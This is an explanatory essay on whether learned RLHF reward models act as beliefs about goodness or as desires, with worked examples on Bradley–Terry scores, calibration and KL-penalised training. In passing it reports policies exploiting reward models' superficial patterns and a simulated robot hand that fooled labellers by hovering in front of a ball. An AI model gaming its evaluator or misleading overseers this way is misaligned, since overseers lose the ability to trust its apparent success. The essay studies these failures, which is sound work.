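# Are learned reward models beliefs about goodness that work as desires?

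## What is a reward model, and why ask whether it is a belief or a desire?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, an estimate of how much people would approve of the response. Chatbot developers use it during training as a cheap substitute for human judges. A second network, called the policy, writes the responses, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy until its responses score well. The policy becomes the chatbot that people use, while the developer normally keeps the reward model.

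Philosophers commonly sort the states that explain action into beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which set what an agent aims at. A reward model looks like a belief about which responses are good, because engineers build it by fitting it to evidence. But when they use it to train the policy, it seems to work as a desire does in a person, because it sets what the rest of the system moves towards. Philosophers disagree about whether one state can be both, and David Lewis argued that a rational agent's desires cannot simply be its beliefs about what is good.

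"Belief" and "desire" here name roles that don't require a reward model to feel anything. The question is which role, if either, the network fills.

### From human judgments to a trained policy

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number as a score, and changes so as to receive higher scores. For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody knows how to write a formula for the score. RLHF trains the chatbot without such a formula, in three steps.

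1. People judge responses. A language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to those judgments. They usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that yields one number. For each pair, the fitting procedure computes both scores and nudges the network's parameters so that the response the person chose comes out ahead. (The rule that links scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry formula, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers one response to the other.) Afterwards the network can score responses that no person has ever read.
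3. Engineers train the policy to raise its score. The policy writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this many times over, with no human judge involved. Engineers usually also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from where it started, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a policy can improve its score in ways that people would not like.

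The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the same procedure but counts the steps differently. Its first step is to teach the policy to answer questions at all, and it treats collecting judgments and fitting the reward model as one step.

The modern form of the reward model dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games without giving them the usual reward. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues credit the basic idea to work from 2012 and earlier. They scaled it up by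 using deep neural networks for both the reward model and the system it trained.

They also compared their reward model to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other, and the difference between two clips' scores likewise gives an estimate of the chance that a person will choose one over the other. So from the start, one could read the reward model as a predictor whose output is a forecast that later choices can confirm or refute.

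In the 2017 experiments, the reward model kept changing while the policy trained, as new human comparisons came in. The recipe that made the method famous trains the reward model first and then the policy. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, engineers trained a reward model on judgments about some 33,000 prompts and then trained the policy against it on about 31,000, by Lambert's figures. An evaluator whose parameters stay fixed while the policy trains is a frozen evaluator. New evidence can no longer correct it, so it is harder to recognize as a belief than one that is still being updated.

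"Evaluator" is the broader term for whatever supplies the score, and by 2026 the classic reward model is one of several kinds. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward now in use: human feedback, automatic checks of answers that a program can verify (mostly in mathematics and coding), and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies as a judge. Developers combine these sources. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes combining fixed rules, trained reward models and AI judges because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Trained reward models give steady scores efficiently, but policies learn to exploit their superficial patterns. AI judges are harder to exploit, but their scores are noisier.

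*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy network itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and is trained at both jobs together. But Lambert reports that AI judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on the tests built to compare them. Human judgments also remain in use. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve its models.

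The classic arrangement is the best place to start on the question of belief and desire, because one network estimates what is good and a separate network acts.

### Credence, desirability and what moves an agent

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, represents both belief and desire as numbers. A credence, written C, is a degree of belief, given as a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Desirability, written V, is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's measure of how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true.

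Take a man who is thinking of walking to the corner shop for butter. His credence that the shop has butter is 0.75. A trip that ends with butter is worth 10 to him, and a trip that ends without it is worth 2, since he at least gets some air. The desirability of going is then an average of the two, weighted by his credences:

V(he goes) = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

If a neighbour tells him that the shop has sold out, the desirability of going falls to 2, although his tastes have not changed. Beliefs therefore affect desires all the time, and nobody in this debate denies it. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that on the standard picture this influence stops at propositions specific enough to settle everything about the world. The desirability of a proposition is a weighted sum of this kind when it could come true in several ways, but a fully specific proposition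 can come true in only one way, so how much the agent wants it does not depend on what the agent believes. In the butter example, the 0.75 reflects what he believes, and the 10 and the 2 would reflect only what he desires if the two outcomes were described in full detail.

A reward model's score doesn't show by itself whether it is a belief or a desire. Philosophers distinguish the two by their direction of fit, which is whether the mental state or the world has to change when they don't match. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the usual illustration in her 1957 book *Intention*. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both pieces of paper have "butter" written on them but the basket contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record, and he corrects it by changing the word. It would be absurd for the shopper to correct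 his list the same way, because his mistake is in the basket, and he has to go back and exchange the margarine. A belief is like the detective's record, which is meant to change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list and moves its owner to change the world.

According to the Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, belief alone never motivates action. The man may be certain that the shop has butter, but he won't get out of his chair unless he also wants some. This view is harder to accept for beliefs about what is good. Suppose he is convinced that it would be good to bring back milk for his neighbour, who is ill. A Humean holds that even this conviction won't move him without a desire, perhaps to help the neighbour or just to do what is good. Humeans can point to people who sincerely agree that they ought to do something but feel no motivation to do it.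 An anti-Humean replies that the conviction can be enough. On this view, anyone who really believed that fetching the milk was good would thereby have some motivation to fetch it, and adding a separate "desire to do good" would explain nothing more.

Anti-Humean views come in several strengths. The one that matters most here makes an exact numerical claim, which Bradley and List state as the thesis that the desire for a proposition is given by the belief that the proposition is desirable. Let A be a proposition, and let Å (Lewis wrote it with a halo) be the proposition that A is good. The thesis, called Desire-as-Belief, is that for a rational agent

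V(A) = C(Å).

According to the thesis that Lewis attacked, if the man's credence that fetching the milk would be good is 0.9, then his desire to fetch it is also 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values that the standard picture treats as separate from beliefs would then be beliefs too.

### One network in two roles

We can compare the reward model with the man with the list. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, and the policy can answer either that air scatters blue light more than red or that the sky reflects the sea. The reward model gives the scattering answer a 0.8 chance of being good and the sea answer a 0.2 chance. These estimates are separate and need not add up to 1. If the second answer were better, both could be 0.8. The example is also simplified, because a real reward model outputs a score on an open-ended scale, and reading that score as a probability of anything,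 let alone of goodness, takes some argument.

In the second step of RLHF, the reward model behaves like the detective's record. If people keep choosing the scattering answer and the reward model scores the sea answer higher, the mismatch counts as an error in the reward model, and the fitting procedure changes the reward model's parameters. At this stage, it differs little from any other forecast, such as a forecast of rain.

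The engineers then freeze the reward model and train the policy. Suppose the policy starts out giving each answer half the time, so its average score is 0.5. The scattering answer scores above that average and the sea answer below it, so the algorithm makes the scattering answer more likely and the sea answer less likely. When the policy gives the scattering answer nine times in ten, the average score has risen to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The reward model's scores stay at 0.8 and 0.2 throughout. As with the shopper's list, if the policy's answers don't match the reward model's scores, the policy has to change. Yet the reward model is the same network as before, with exactly the same parameters.

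A Humean can reply that the reward model is entirely a belief, and that the desire is in the instruction to raise the score, which engineers wrote into the training algorithm. Similarly, a shopper could use the detective's record to do next week's shopping, but that would not make the record a desire. The record would guide the shopping only because someone who wanted groceries had decided to follow it.

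This may be right, but it is less decisive than it looks. The instruction to raise the score contains nothing about skies, helpfulness, or any other feature of a good answer. If the two scores were swapped, the same algorithm would push the policy towards the sea answer just as steadily. Everything that determines the direction is in the reward model. If a desire is whatever fixes an agent's direction, the algorithm looks more like a means of moving in that direction than a desire. An anti-Humean could say that this is a case we can inspect in which an estimate of goodness steers behaviour, with nothing added except a general disposition to follow such estimates.

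Whether we read the reward model as a belief or a desire also affects how we explain failures. Policies sometimes find responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. If the reward model is a belief, the belief was false, and evidence could have corrected it. If it is a desire, the responses satisfied it, and we can only object that the desire was a bad one.

The question in the title is therefore three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Is the reward model's score a credence, and if so, in what? Does the score motivate anything, or does all the motivation come from the training algorithm? If the score is a credence and also motivates, can a single state do both without the contradiction that Lewis claimed to find?

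## Is a reward model's score a degree of belief, and about what?

A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, in a claim that can be true or false, but a typical reward model outputs numbers like 7.4 or −2.1. Whether such a number expresses a credence depends on how engineers trained the model.

### Scoring one response and comparing two

The simplest design is a pointwise classifier, which takes one response at a time and outputs the probability that it will meet with approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one at Meta from the heart emojis that users can leave on the company's chatbot's messages. They collected a million messages, marked each 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, and trained a language model with an added output layer to predict the mark. On the face of it, the output of the resulting model, P[Love],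 is a degree of belief in a definite proposition, that the user will leave a heart on this message.

Even here, the raw output needs correcting. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, but Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in the training data to give the network enough examples. That multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111. If the network fitted its training data perfectly, an output of 0.5 would correspond to roughly a 0.9% chance of a heart in real use. Since the engineers know the multiplier, they can divide the output's odds by it to get a number that can serve as a credence.

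The more common design learns from comparisons by the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2,

P(y1 is preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and the answer about scattered light scores 2.386 while the answer about the sea scores 1. The gap is 1.386, and e^(−1.386) is 0.25, so the probability that a person prefers the scattering answer is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so the probability stays the same.

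Training doesn't remove this freedom. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, it is 0.22 if the person picks the scattering answer and 1.61 if they pick the sea, whether or not we add 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that shifting all of a prompt's scores together leaves every preference probability unchanged, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. The shift can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 7 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores 3 on another.

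A single Bradley–Terry score is not a credence in anything. The gap between two scores is a better candidate, because it determines the probability that a person comparing the two responses will choose the first, which is a claim that can turn out true or false. The loss also favours an accurate probability. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability is 0.8, so a forecaster scored by this rule would do best to report their actual credence.

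The formula restricts which credences a model can have. If people prefer y1 to y2 with probability 0.8, and y2 to y3 with probability 0.8, the two score gaps add up to 2.773, and the model must give y1 a 0.94 probability of being preferred to y3. The rules of probability don't require this. People might well prefer y3 to y1, perhaps because comparing the two directly draws attention to a flaw nobody had noticed, and no assignment of single scores could represent all three preferences.

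We can get a number for a single response by choosing a reference response for each prompt and asking how likely people are to prefer the new response to it. The reference supplies the missing zero point, but the resulting credence is only about whether people prefer the response to the reference, which they may do even if both are bad. In Lewis's formula, the proposition Å is that A is good. Whether goodness comes in degrees will also affect his argument.

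### Calibration

Any program can output numbers between 0 and 1, so before treating them as credences, we would want them to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of weather forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The paper also shows how calibration can hide errors. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance for two equally common kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecasts are right on average but wrong for both kinds.

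Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, take the absolute difference between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets 0.

Thies and colleagues measured this for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a test that gives four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. They left out one category, in which several responses can be correct. To calculate each response's probability of being the best, they used the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. For instance, if the scattering answer scored 1.386 higher than each of the other three, its probability would be 4/7, or 0.57. They then sorted the probabilities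 for all four responses into ten bins.

Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. A model's calibration rank agreed most closely with its rank on safety and keeping to the question, and least closely with its rank on mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies gradually in the first two tasks, whereas one small slip can ruin an answer in mathematics, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness there.

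A low calibration error is not enough by itself. On a test where one response in four is correct, a program that outputs 0.25 every time has a calibration error of 0 but is useless for telling correct responses from incorrect ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore relies on measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the response is correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a program that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

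Agnihotri and Kapoor tested three systems on 1,723 items from RewardBench 2. They randomly split the items in half twenty times, each time using labelled examples from one half to convert each system's output into a probability and testing those probabilities on the other half. With 100 labels, an ordinary reward model that outputs one score reached a Brier score of 0.153 (lower is better). A "decision model", which is a language model with a new output layer that gives a probability for each option, reached 0.214. An AI judge built on the same underlying language model, with probabilities read from its next-word predictions, reached 0.215. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the decision model, so they had no motive to favour the ordinary reward model, which was also less than a third the size of the decision model.

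The 100 labels matter to whether the score is a degree of belief, because training on comparisons leaves the zero point of the scores undetermined and the labels set it. The reward model evidently contained a good deal of information about which responses were correct, but turning that information into a probability required extra data and someone's decision about what to label. With labels for politeness, the same procedure would have turned the same scores into probabilities of politeness, though perhaps inaccurate ones.

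Calibration results elsewhere vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% for a baseline reward model on the original RewardBench, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two models it introduces. On the same benchmark, *RewardUQ* (2026) reports errors below 10% for several designs, with the smaller models slightly overconfident when their predicted probabilities were far from 0.5. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.76% on another test, RM-Bench, after fitting two conversion parameters on half the data. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests and conversions differ, but they suggest that some reward models are fairly well calibrated and others are not, and that a modest amount of labelled data can improve calibration a lot. All of them come from fixed sets of responses, and calibration can fail when a policy in training starts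 to produce new ones.

### Uncertainty about the score itself

A Bradley–Terry probability of 0.5 can mean that people are evenly split between the two responses, or that the network's training data included nothing like them. The score gap is 0 in both cases, but more data would probably change it only in the second. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents the two separately. It uses a random variable for the variation in human preferences and a probability distribution over the weights of the network's last layer for the model's own uncertainty.

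Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, keep the Bradley–Terry probability and add a measure of how much evidence supports it. Their network outputs a score and a second number for each response. The difference between two responses' scores gives the Bradley–Terry preference probability μ, and the second number helps determine a concentration τ. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution over the true preference probability, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ.

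If μ is 0.8, the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.16 when τ is 5 and 0.04 when τ is 100. If one more person compares the two responses and picks the less favored one, the standard Bayesian update for a Beta distribution lowers the mean from 0.80 to 0.67 in the first case and only to 0.79 in the second. Two agents can therefore have the same credence of 0.8 but differ greatly in how much they would change it given new evidence, and an ordinary reward model's score doesn't show this difference.

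Hong and colleagues' reward model can also take examples of people's preferences as part of its input. As they supplied more examples, its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8%, with no change to its parameters. So a frozen network can still respond to evidence in its input, although the classic reward model receives only a prompt and a response.

Another approach puts bounds on each score. *RewardUQ* compares several ways to do this, including ensembles, in which engineers train several output layers from different starting points and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. If the scattering answer scores 2.386 ± 0.3 and the sea answer 1 ± 0.3, the gap lies between 0.786 and 1.986, and the preference probability between 0.69 and 0.88. Because of shift-invariance, two members of an ensemble could agree on every comparison and still give scores 5 apart. The spread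 would then be large even though they disagree about nothing a person could confirm or refute. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls every member's scores towards zero.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of quality ratings. The probability that people prefer one response to another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than a rating drawn from the second's. A distribution can have two peaks when annotators disagree. Comparisons alone would not determine what the ratings mean, so the method can also use human labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie regions of the scale to levels of quality. A 0.7 probability that a response belongs in the "good" region has the right form for C(Å), because it is a credence about one response.

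Policy training still needs one number per response, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) addresses which number to use. Suppose a response's score is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy has strength 1. The average score is 1. One Bayesian derivation, which treats the exponential of the score as a probability that the response is optimal, gives an effective score of 1.43, so uncertainty raises the score. Many engineers instead lower the score for uncertainty, to discourage the policy from exploiting responses that the reward model has little information about. These methods can produce different scores from the same distribution. The score used to train the policy therefore combines a belief with an attitude to risk that the belief does not determine.

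### Approval or goodness

Even if a reward model passes every calibration test, its credences could be about whether this labeller will approve of the response, whether people would approve on reflection, or whether the response is good.

The training procedure suggests that the score is about the labeller's approval. If beliefs are states that change to match the world, we can ask which mismatches make the reward model change. Training lowers a high score for a true answer that labellers dislike, and raises a low score for a false answer that they like. In both cases the reward model was right about which answer was better, but training treats its score as an error. More data doesn't fix this. As Hong and colleagues note, with enough comparisons a Bradley–Terry model converges on the true distribution of preferences, but those are the labellers' preferences, whatever their merits.

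P[Love] shows how much approval and goodness can differ. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart on a message that turns them down. Such a low score is correct as a forecast of hearts but mistaken as a judgment of how good the refusal was. Han and colleagues treated hearts as only part of goodness, and also trained the policy on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

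It can also be unclear what labellers are approving of. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that most methods assume people choose between two clips by their total reward. They propose that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but the second shows better driving. Their account predicted the choices they collected from people in a simple simulated world better than total reward did. The same choices can therefore support different scores, depending on what we assume people were responding to.

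A harder problem arises when labellers are wrong about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Watching on video, they sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of it. They valued the right outcome, a grasped ball, but falsely believed it had happened.

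Lang and Forré express this algebraically. They describe the AI's behaviour by its features, each present to some degree, and weight each feature by how much the person values it. The behaviour's true value is the sum of each feature's degree multiplied by its weight. The person's feedback is the same sum, but it uses the degrees the person believes are present. If "ball grasped" has a weight of 1, the hand in front of the ball has a true value of 0 but receives feedback of 1, because the person believes the ball is grasped. A reward model trained on this feedback learns to score the behaviour as 1.

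If we knew what the person believed, we could credit the approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it. Whether this recovers the person's values depends on how varied the beliefs are. Take a labeller who cares about correctness and tone, and who assumes that every confident answer is correct and every hesitant one wrong. If this labeller gives a confident answer 3, we learn only that the weights of correctness and confidence add up to 3. We still don't know the weight of confidence alone, which is the value of a confident wrong answer. If the labeller then recognizes one confident answer as wrong and gives it −1, we learn that confidence has a weight of −1 and correctness a weight of 4. Lang and Forré prove a general version: we can recover the values if the combinations of features that the person believes are present span the combinations that can really occur. The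 result is theoretical, since nobody has a full list of the features that a labeller cares about, and their suggestion to approximate one with a large pretrained model is preliminary.

They also mention a limiting case with only one feature, goodness itself. Feedback then measures how much goodness the person giving it believes is there. They set this case aside because building such a model would require already knowing the person's true values. Still, it suggests that an ordinary reward model can naturally be described as a prediction of other people's beliefs about goodness. Someone who can predict exactly what the weather forecaster will announce tonight has accurate beliefs about the announcement, but whether they should also expect rain depends on how reliable the forecaster is.

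Some philosophers would say that this separates approval from goodness too sharply. On response-dependent theories of value, to be good is to draw a certain reaction from suitable people in suitable conditions, much as to be red might be to look red to normal observers in daylight. Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defends one such theory, on which, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, including the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. If such a theory is true, a credence that suitably idealized people would approve of a response is a credence that the response is good.

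This is a good defence of approval on reflection, but it doesn't apply to the approval that reward models learn from. Lang and Forré list three things that an evaluator may lack: access to everything the AI did, the capacity to assess it (as with a long mathematical proof), and enough access to their own values to put a number on the result. Asking for comparisons helps with the third, because choosing is easier than scoring, but it doesn't supply missing information or competence. The contractors who trained Christiano and colleagues' reward model took only a few seconds over each choice, far short of the fullest imaginative acquaintance. Real labellers may also be swayed by flattery, which an ideal judge would presumably discount.

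Some of these shortcomings are fairly harmless. Suppose idealized people would prefer one response with probability 0.9, but one label in five is a coin toss because the labeller wasn't paying attention. The observed frequency is then 0.82, and the score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52, but the better response still scores higher. A false belief that most labellers share is more serious because it can give the worse response the higher score, and collecting more labels from the same people will only reinforce the error.

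*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as basic. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that rational choice theory cannot determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes instead to judge an assistant by standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on. If goodness means meeting such standards, labels can still be evidence of it, particularly when labellers follow written guidelines that express the standards. Labels are weaker evidence when the guidelines are poor or the labellers misunderstand them.

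On all of these accounts, getting from "labellers will approve of this" to "this is good" requires a further inference, and the classic reward model contains no estimate of how reliable that inference is. The developers make the inference when they decide to train a policy on the score. The more defensible reading of Å for a reward model is therefore "a labeller would approve of A". Lewis's thesis can still apply on this reading, because V(A) = C(Å) has the same mathematical form whichever proposition we choose for Å.

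## Does a reward model act as a desire once a policy is optimized against it?

Training a policy against a frozen reward model may turn the reward model's estimates into a desire. This depends partly on how the scores affect the policy's behaviour, which is known exactly for the standard form of training.

### From scores to behaviour

Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

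J(π) = average score − β × D(π, π_ref).

The average is over the policy π's own responses to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the policy before this stage of training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)) over the policy's own responses. It is 0 if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference policy would rarely give. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

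If β were 0, the best policy would give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, although a language model should be able to write varied responses. Removing the penalty can also make the responses incoherent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Without the penalty, it produced gibberish full of cheerful words.

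With β above 0, the best policy is

π*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to express the score r in terms of π*, and put the result into J. Everything collapses to

J(π) = β log Z − β × D(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are the same, so J is largest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof and notes that the result is old.

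In the sky example, the reward model's credences that the scattering and sea answers are good are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the reference policy gives these answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and each score is the natural logarithm of the credence, so the scores are −0.22 and −1.61. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is just the credence. The weights are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the best policy gives the scattering answer with probability 0.24/0.38 = 0.63. Its J is −0.97, compared with −1.19 for the unchanged reference policy and −1.43 for always giving the scattering answer, which is therefore worse than not training at all. With β = 0.5, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is smaller. The credences are squared in the weights, which become 0.192 and 0.028, and the probability of the scattering answer rises to 0.87.

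Only the difference between the scores matters, because adding the same number to both multiplies both weights by the same factor. So a Bradley–Terry reward model determines a definite policy even though its scores have no fixed zero point.

The figure of 0.63 is also the probability that a response from the reference policy is the scattering answer, given that the response is good. Suppose we draw 1,000 responses from the reference policy, about 300 scattering and 700 sea, and keep each one with a probability equal to the reward model's credence that it is good. That leaves 240 scattering answers and 140 sea answers, so 63% of those kept are scattering answers. Korbak and colleagues work through a similar case, in which the score is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. The best policy is then the original language model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

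They conclude that training with the penalty is Bayesian inference, and that reward maximization is a poor framework for it. They add that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades a language model, while some methods work well by moving the model towards a target distribution without maximizing any reward.

If this is right, training resembles updating a prior on evidence, but something like a desire still comes in when engineers choose what to condition on. In ordinary updating, someone has learned something, and nobody has learned that the policy's next response will be good. Training starts from the supposition that the response is good and makes the policy respond as it probably would if that were true. Suppose the man who is out of butter reasons, "If I came home with butter, I would probably have gone to the corner shop." The inference is sound, but it leads him to go to the shop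 only if he sets about making the supposition true. Engineers could just as well condition a language model on being offensive, and nothing in the inference determines which condition they choose.

How strongly the credences affect the policy is also a choice. Setting β = 0.5 squares the credences, which is the right way to update if two independent judges have both found the response good, but counts the same evidence twice if there was only one judge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the penalty as setting the size of the update, which is modest when the penalty is strong. The form of the score also changes how strongly the same credences affect the policy. If we use the credences themselves as scores and set β = 1, the scattering answer gets 0.44 instead of 0.63. If we use the log odds, as Ziegler and colleagues did in one experiment, it gets 0.87.

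The formula describes the target of training, and real training may stop short of it. In the log-odds experiment, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible policy and compare it with the one they trained. After two million continuations, a significant gap remained, though more training largely closed it.

### Swapping the scores and reversing the sign

The case for calling the reward model a desire rests on the fact that replacing it changes what the policy does. Ziegler and colleagues trained the same language model against two different reward models. One reward model was trained on the choices of people who picked the most positive and happy continuation of a passage, and the other on the choices of people who picked the most vividly descriptive one. With 5,000 comparisons each, the resulting policies wrote quite different text. In a continuation from the first, a police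 constable looks up from some papers and smiles at his visitors, while in one from the second, a woman crouches in the moonlight with wide eyes and a tense body. Labellers preferred the trained policies' continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description.

We would naturally say that the first policy aims at cheerfulness and the second at vividness. The training procedure was nearly the same for both, so the difference in aim came from the reward models. If a person's writing changed like this on every subject, we would say the person now wanted something else.

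The same is true of the sky example. If we swap the two credences, so that the scattering answer gets 0.2 and the sea answer 0.8, the best policy for β = 1 gives the scattering answer with probability 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10.

If we restore the original credences but reverse the sign of the scores, so that training lowers them, the weights become 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and the probability of the scattering answer is again about 0.10. The two policies are identical, so someone who saw only the policy could not tell whether engineers had trained it to score high on a reward model that favours the sea answer or low on one that favours the scattering answer.

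But we can tell the two cases apart by testing the reward model. After the swap, it would get new comparisons about the sky wrong, while after the sign reversal, it would predict people's choices as well as ever. Since the sign reversal changes the behaviour to its opposite without changing the belief, the belief alone can't have set the direction of the behaviour. The motivating part looks like the instruction to raise the score.

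While Ziegler and colleagues were training a policy to write text with positive sentiment, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original language model, so the policy kept writing natural language while becoming as negative as possible. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting labellers halt training, much as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

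Because the reward's sign was wrong, the policy was trained to produce what the reward model predicted people would hate. The output was "maximally bad" because those predictions were accurate. A less accurate belief about what people hate would have led to a less offensive policy.

An anti-Humean could reply that the link between judging something good and being moved to do it holds only for rational agents. An agent that judges accurately what is good and then does the worst thing it can might be a prime example of irrationality. But it's hard to see what is irrational about the reversed training run. The reversed objective has a best policy, just as the original does, and the same algorithm can approach it. The reversal was a mistake only because the researchers wanted cheerful text.

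A more modest reply is that the reward model supplies part of a desire. The sign determines only whether the policy is optimized to maximize or minimize the reward, and the reward model supplies the rest of the aim, so the desire may not lie in either one alone.

Even this does little to support the view that beliefs about goodness are special. In the log-odds experiment, the score came from a classifier that Ziegler and colleagues had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Its output is a belief about the tone of product reviews, and it steered a policy that wrote fiction by the same mechanism as a belief about goodness would have. Engineers could also use a forecast of rain as the score. If beliefs about goodness motivated by their own nature, we would expect them to work differently here from beliefs about reviews or rain, and they don't. In this arrangement, an estimate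 gets its power to motivate from the role engineers have given it, much as a Humean would expect.

### Whose desire it would be

A desire has to belong to someone or something, and the developer is the simplest candidate. The developer wants the chatbot to give good answers, and the reward model estimates which answers are good. Together these explain why training goes the way it does, in the ordinary Humean pattern of a desire plus a belief. Attributing the desire to the developer also explains why the reversed sign was a bug, since it frustrated what the researchers wanted. The developer may have no opinion about most of the answers but can still want good ones, just as someone who asks a knowledgeable friend to choose the wine wants a good bottle without having a particular one in mind.

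The reward model is more plausibly a desire of the system itself when the system uses it to make each choice. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a program shows the user the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay the same. If the policy gives the scattering answer with probability 0.3, the user sees it whenever at least one of the n responses contains it, which has probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 0.76 for n = 4 and 0.997 for n = 16. The probability returns to 0.3 as soon as the reward model is removed. If the program picks the lowest score instead, the probability for n = 4 is 0.3⁴, or 0.008, so the sign of the reward matters here too.

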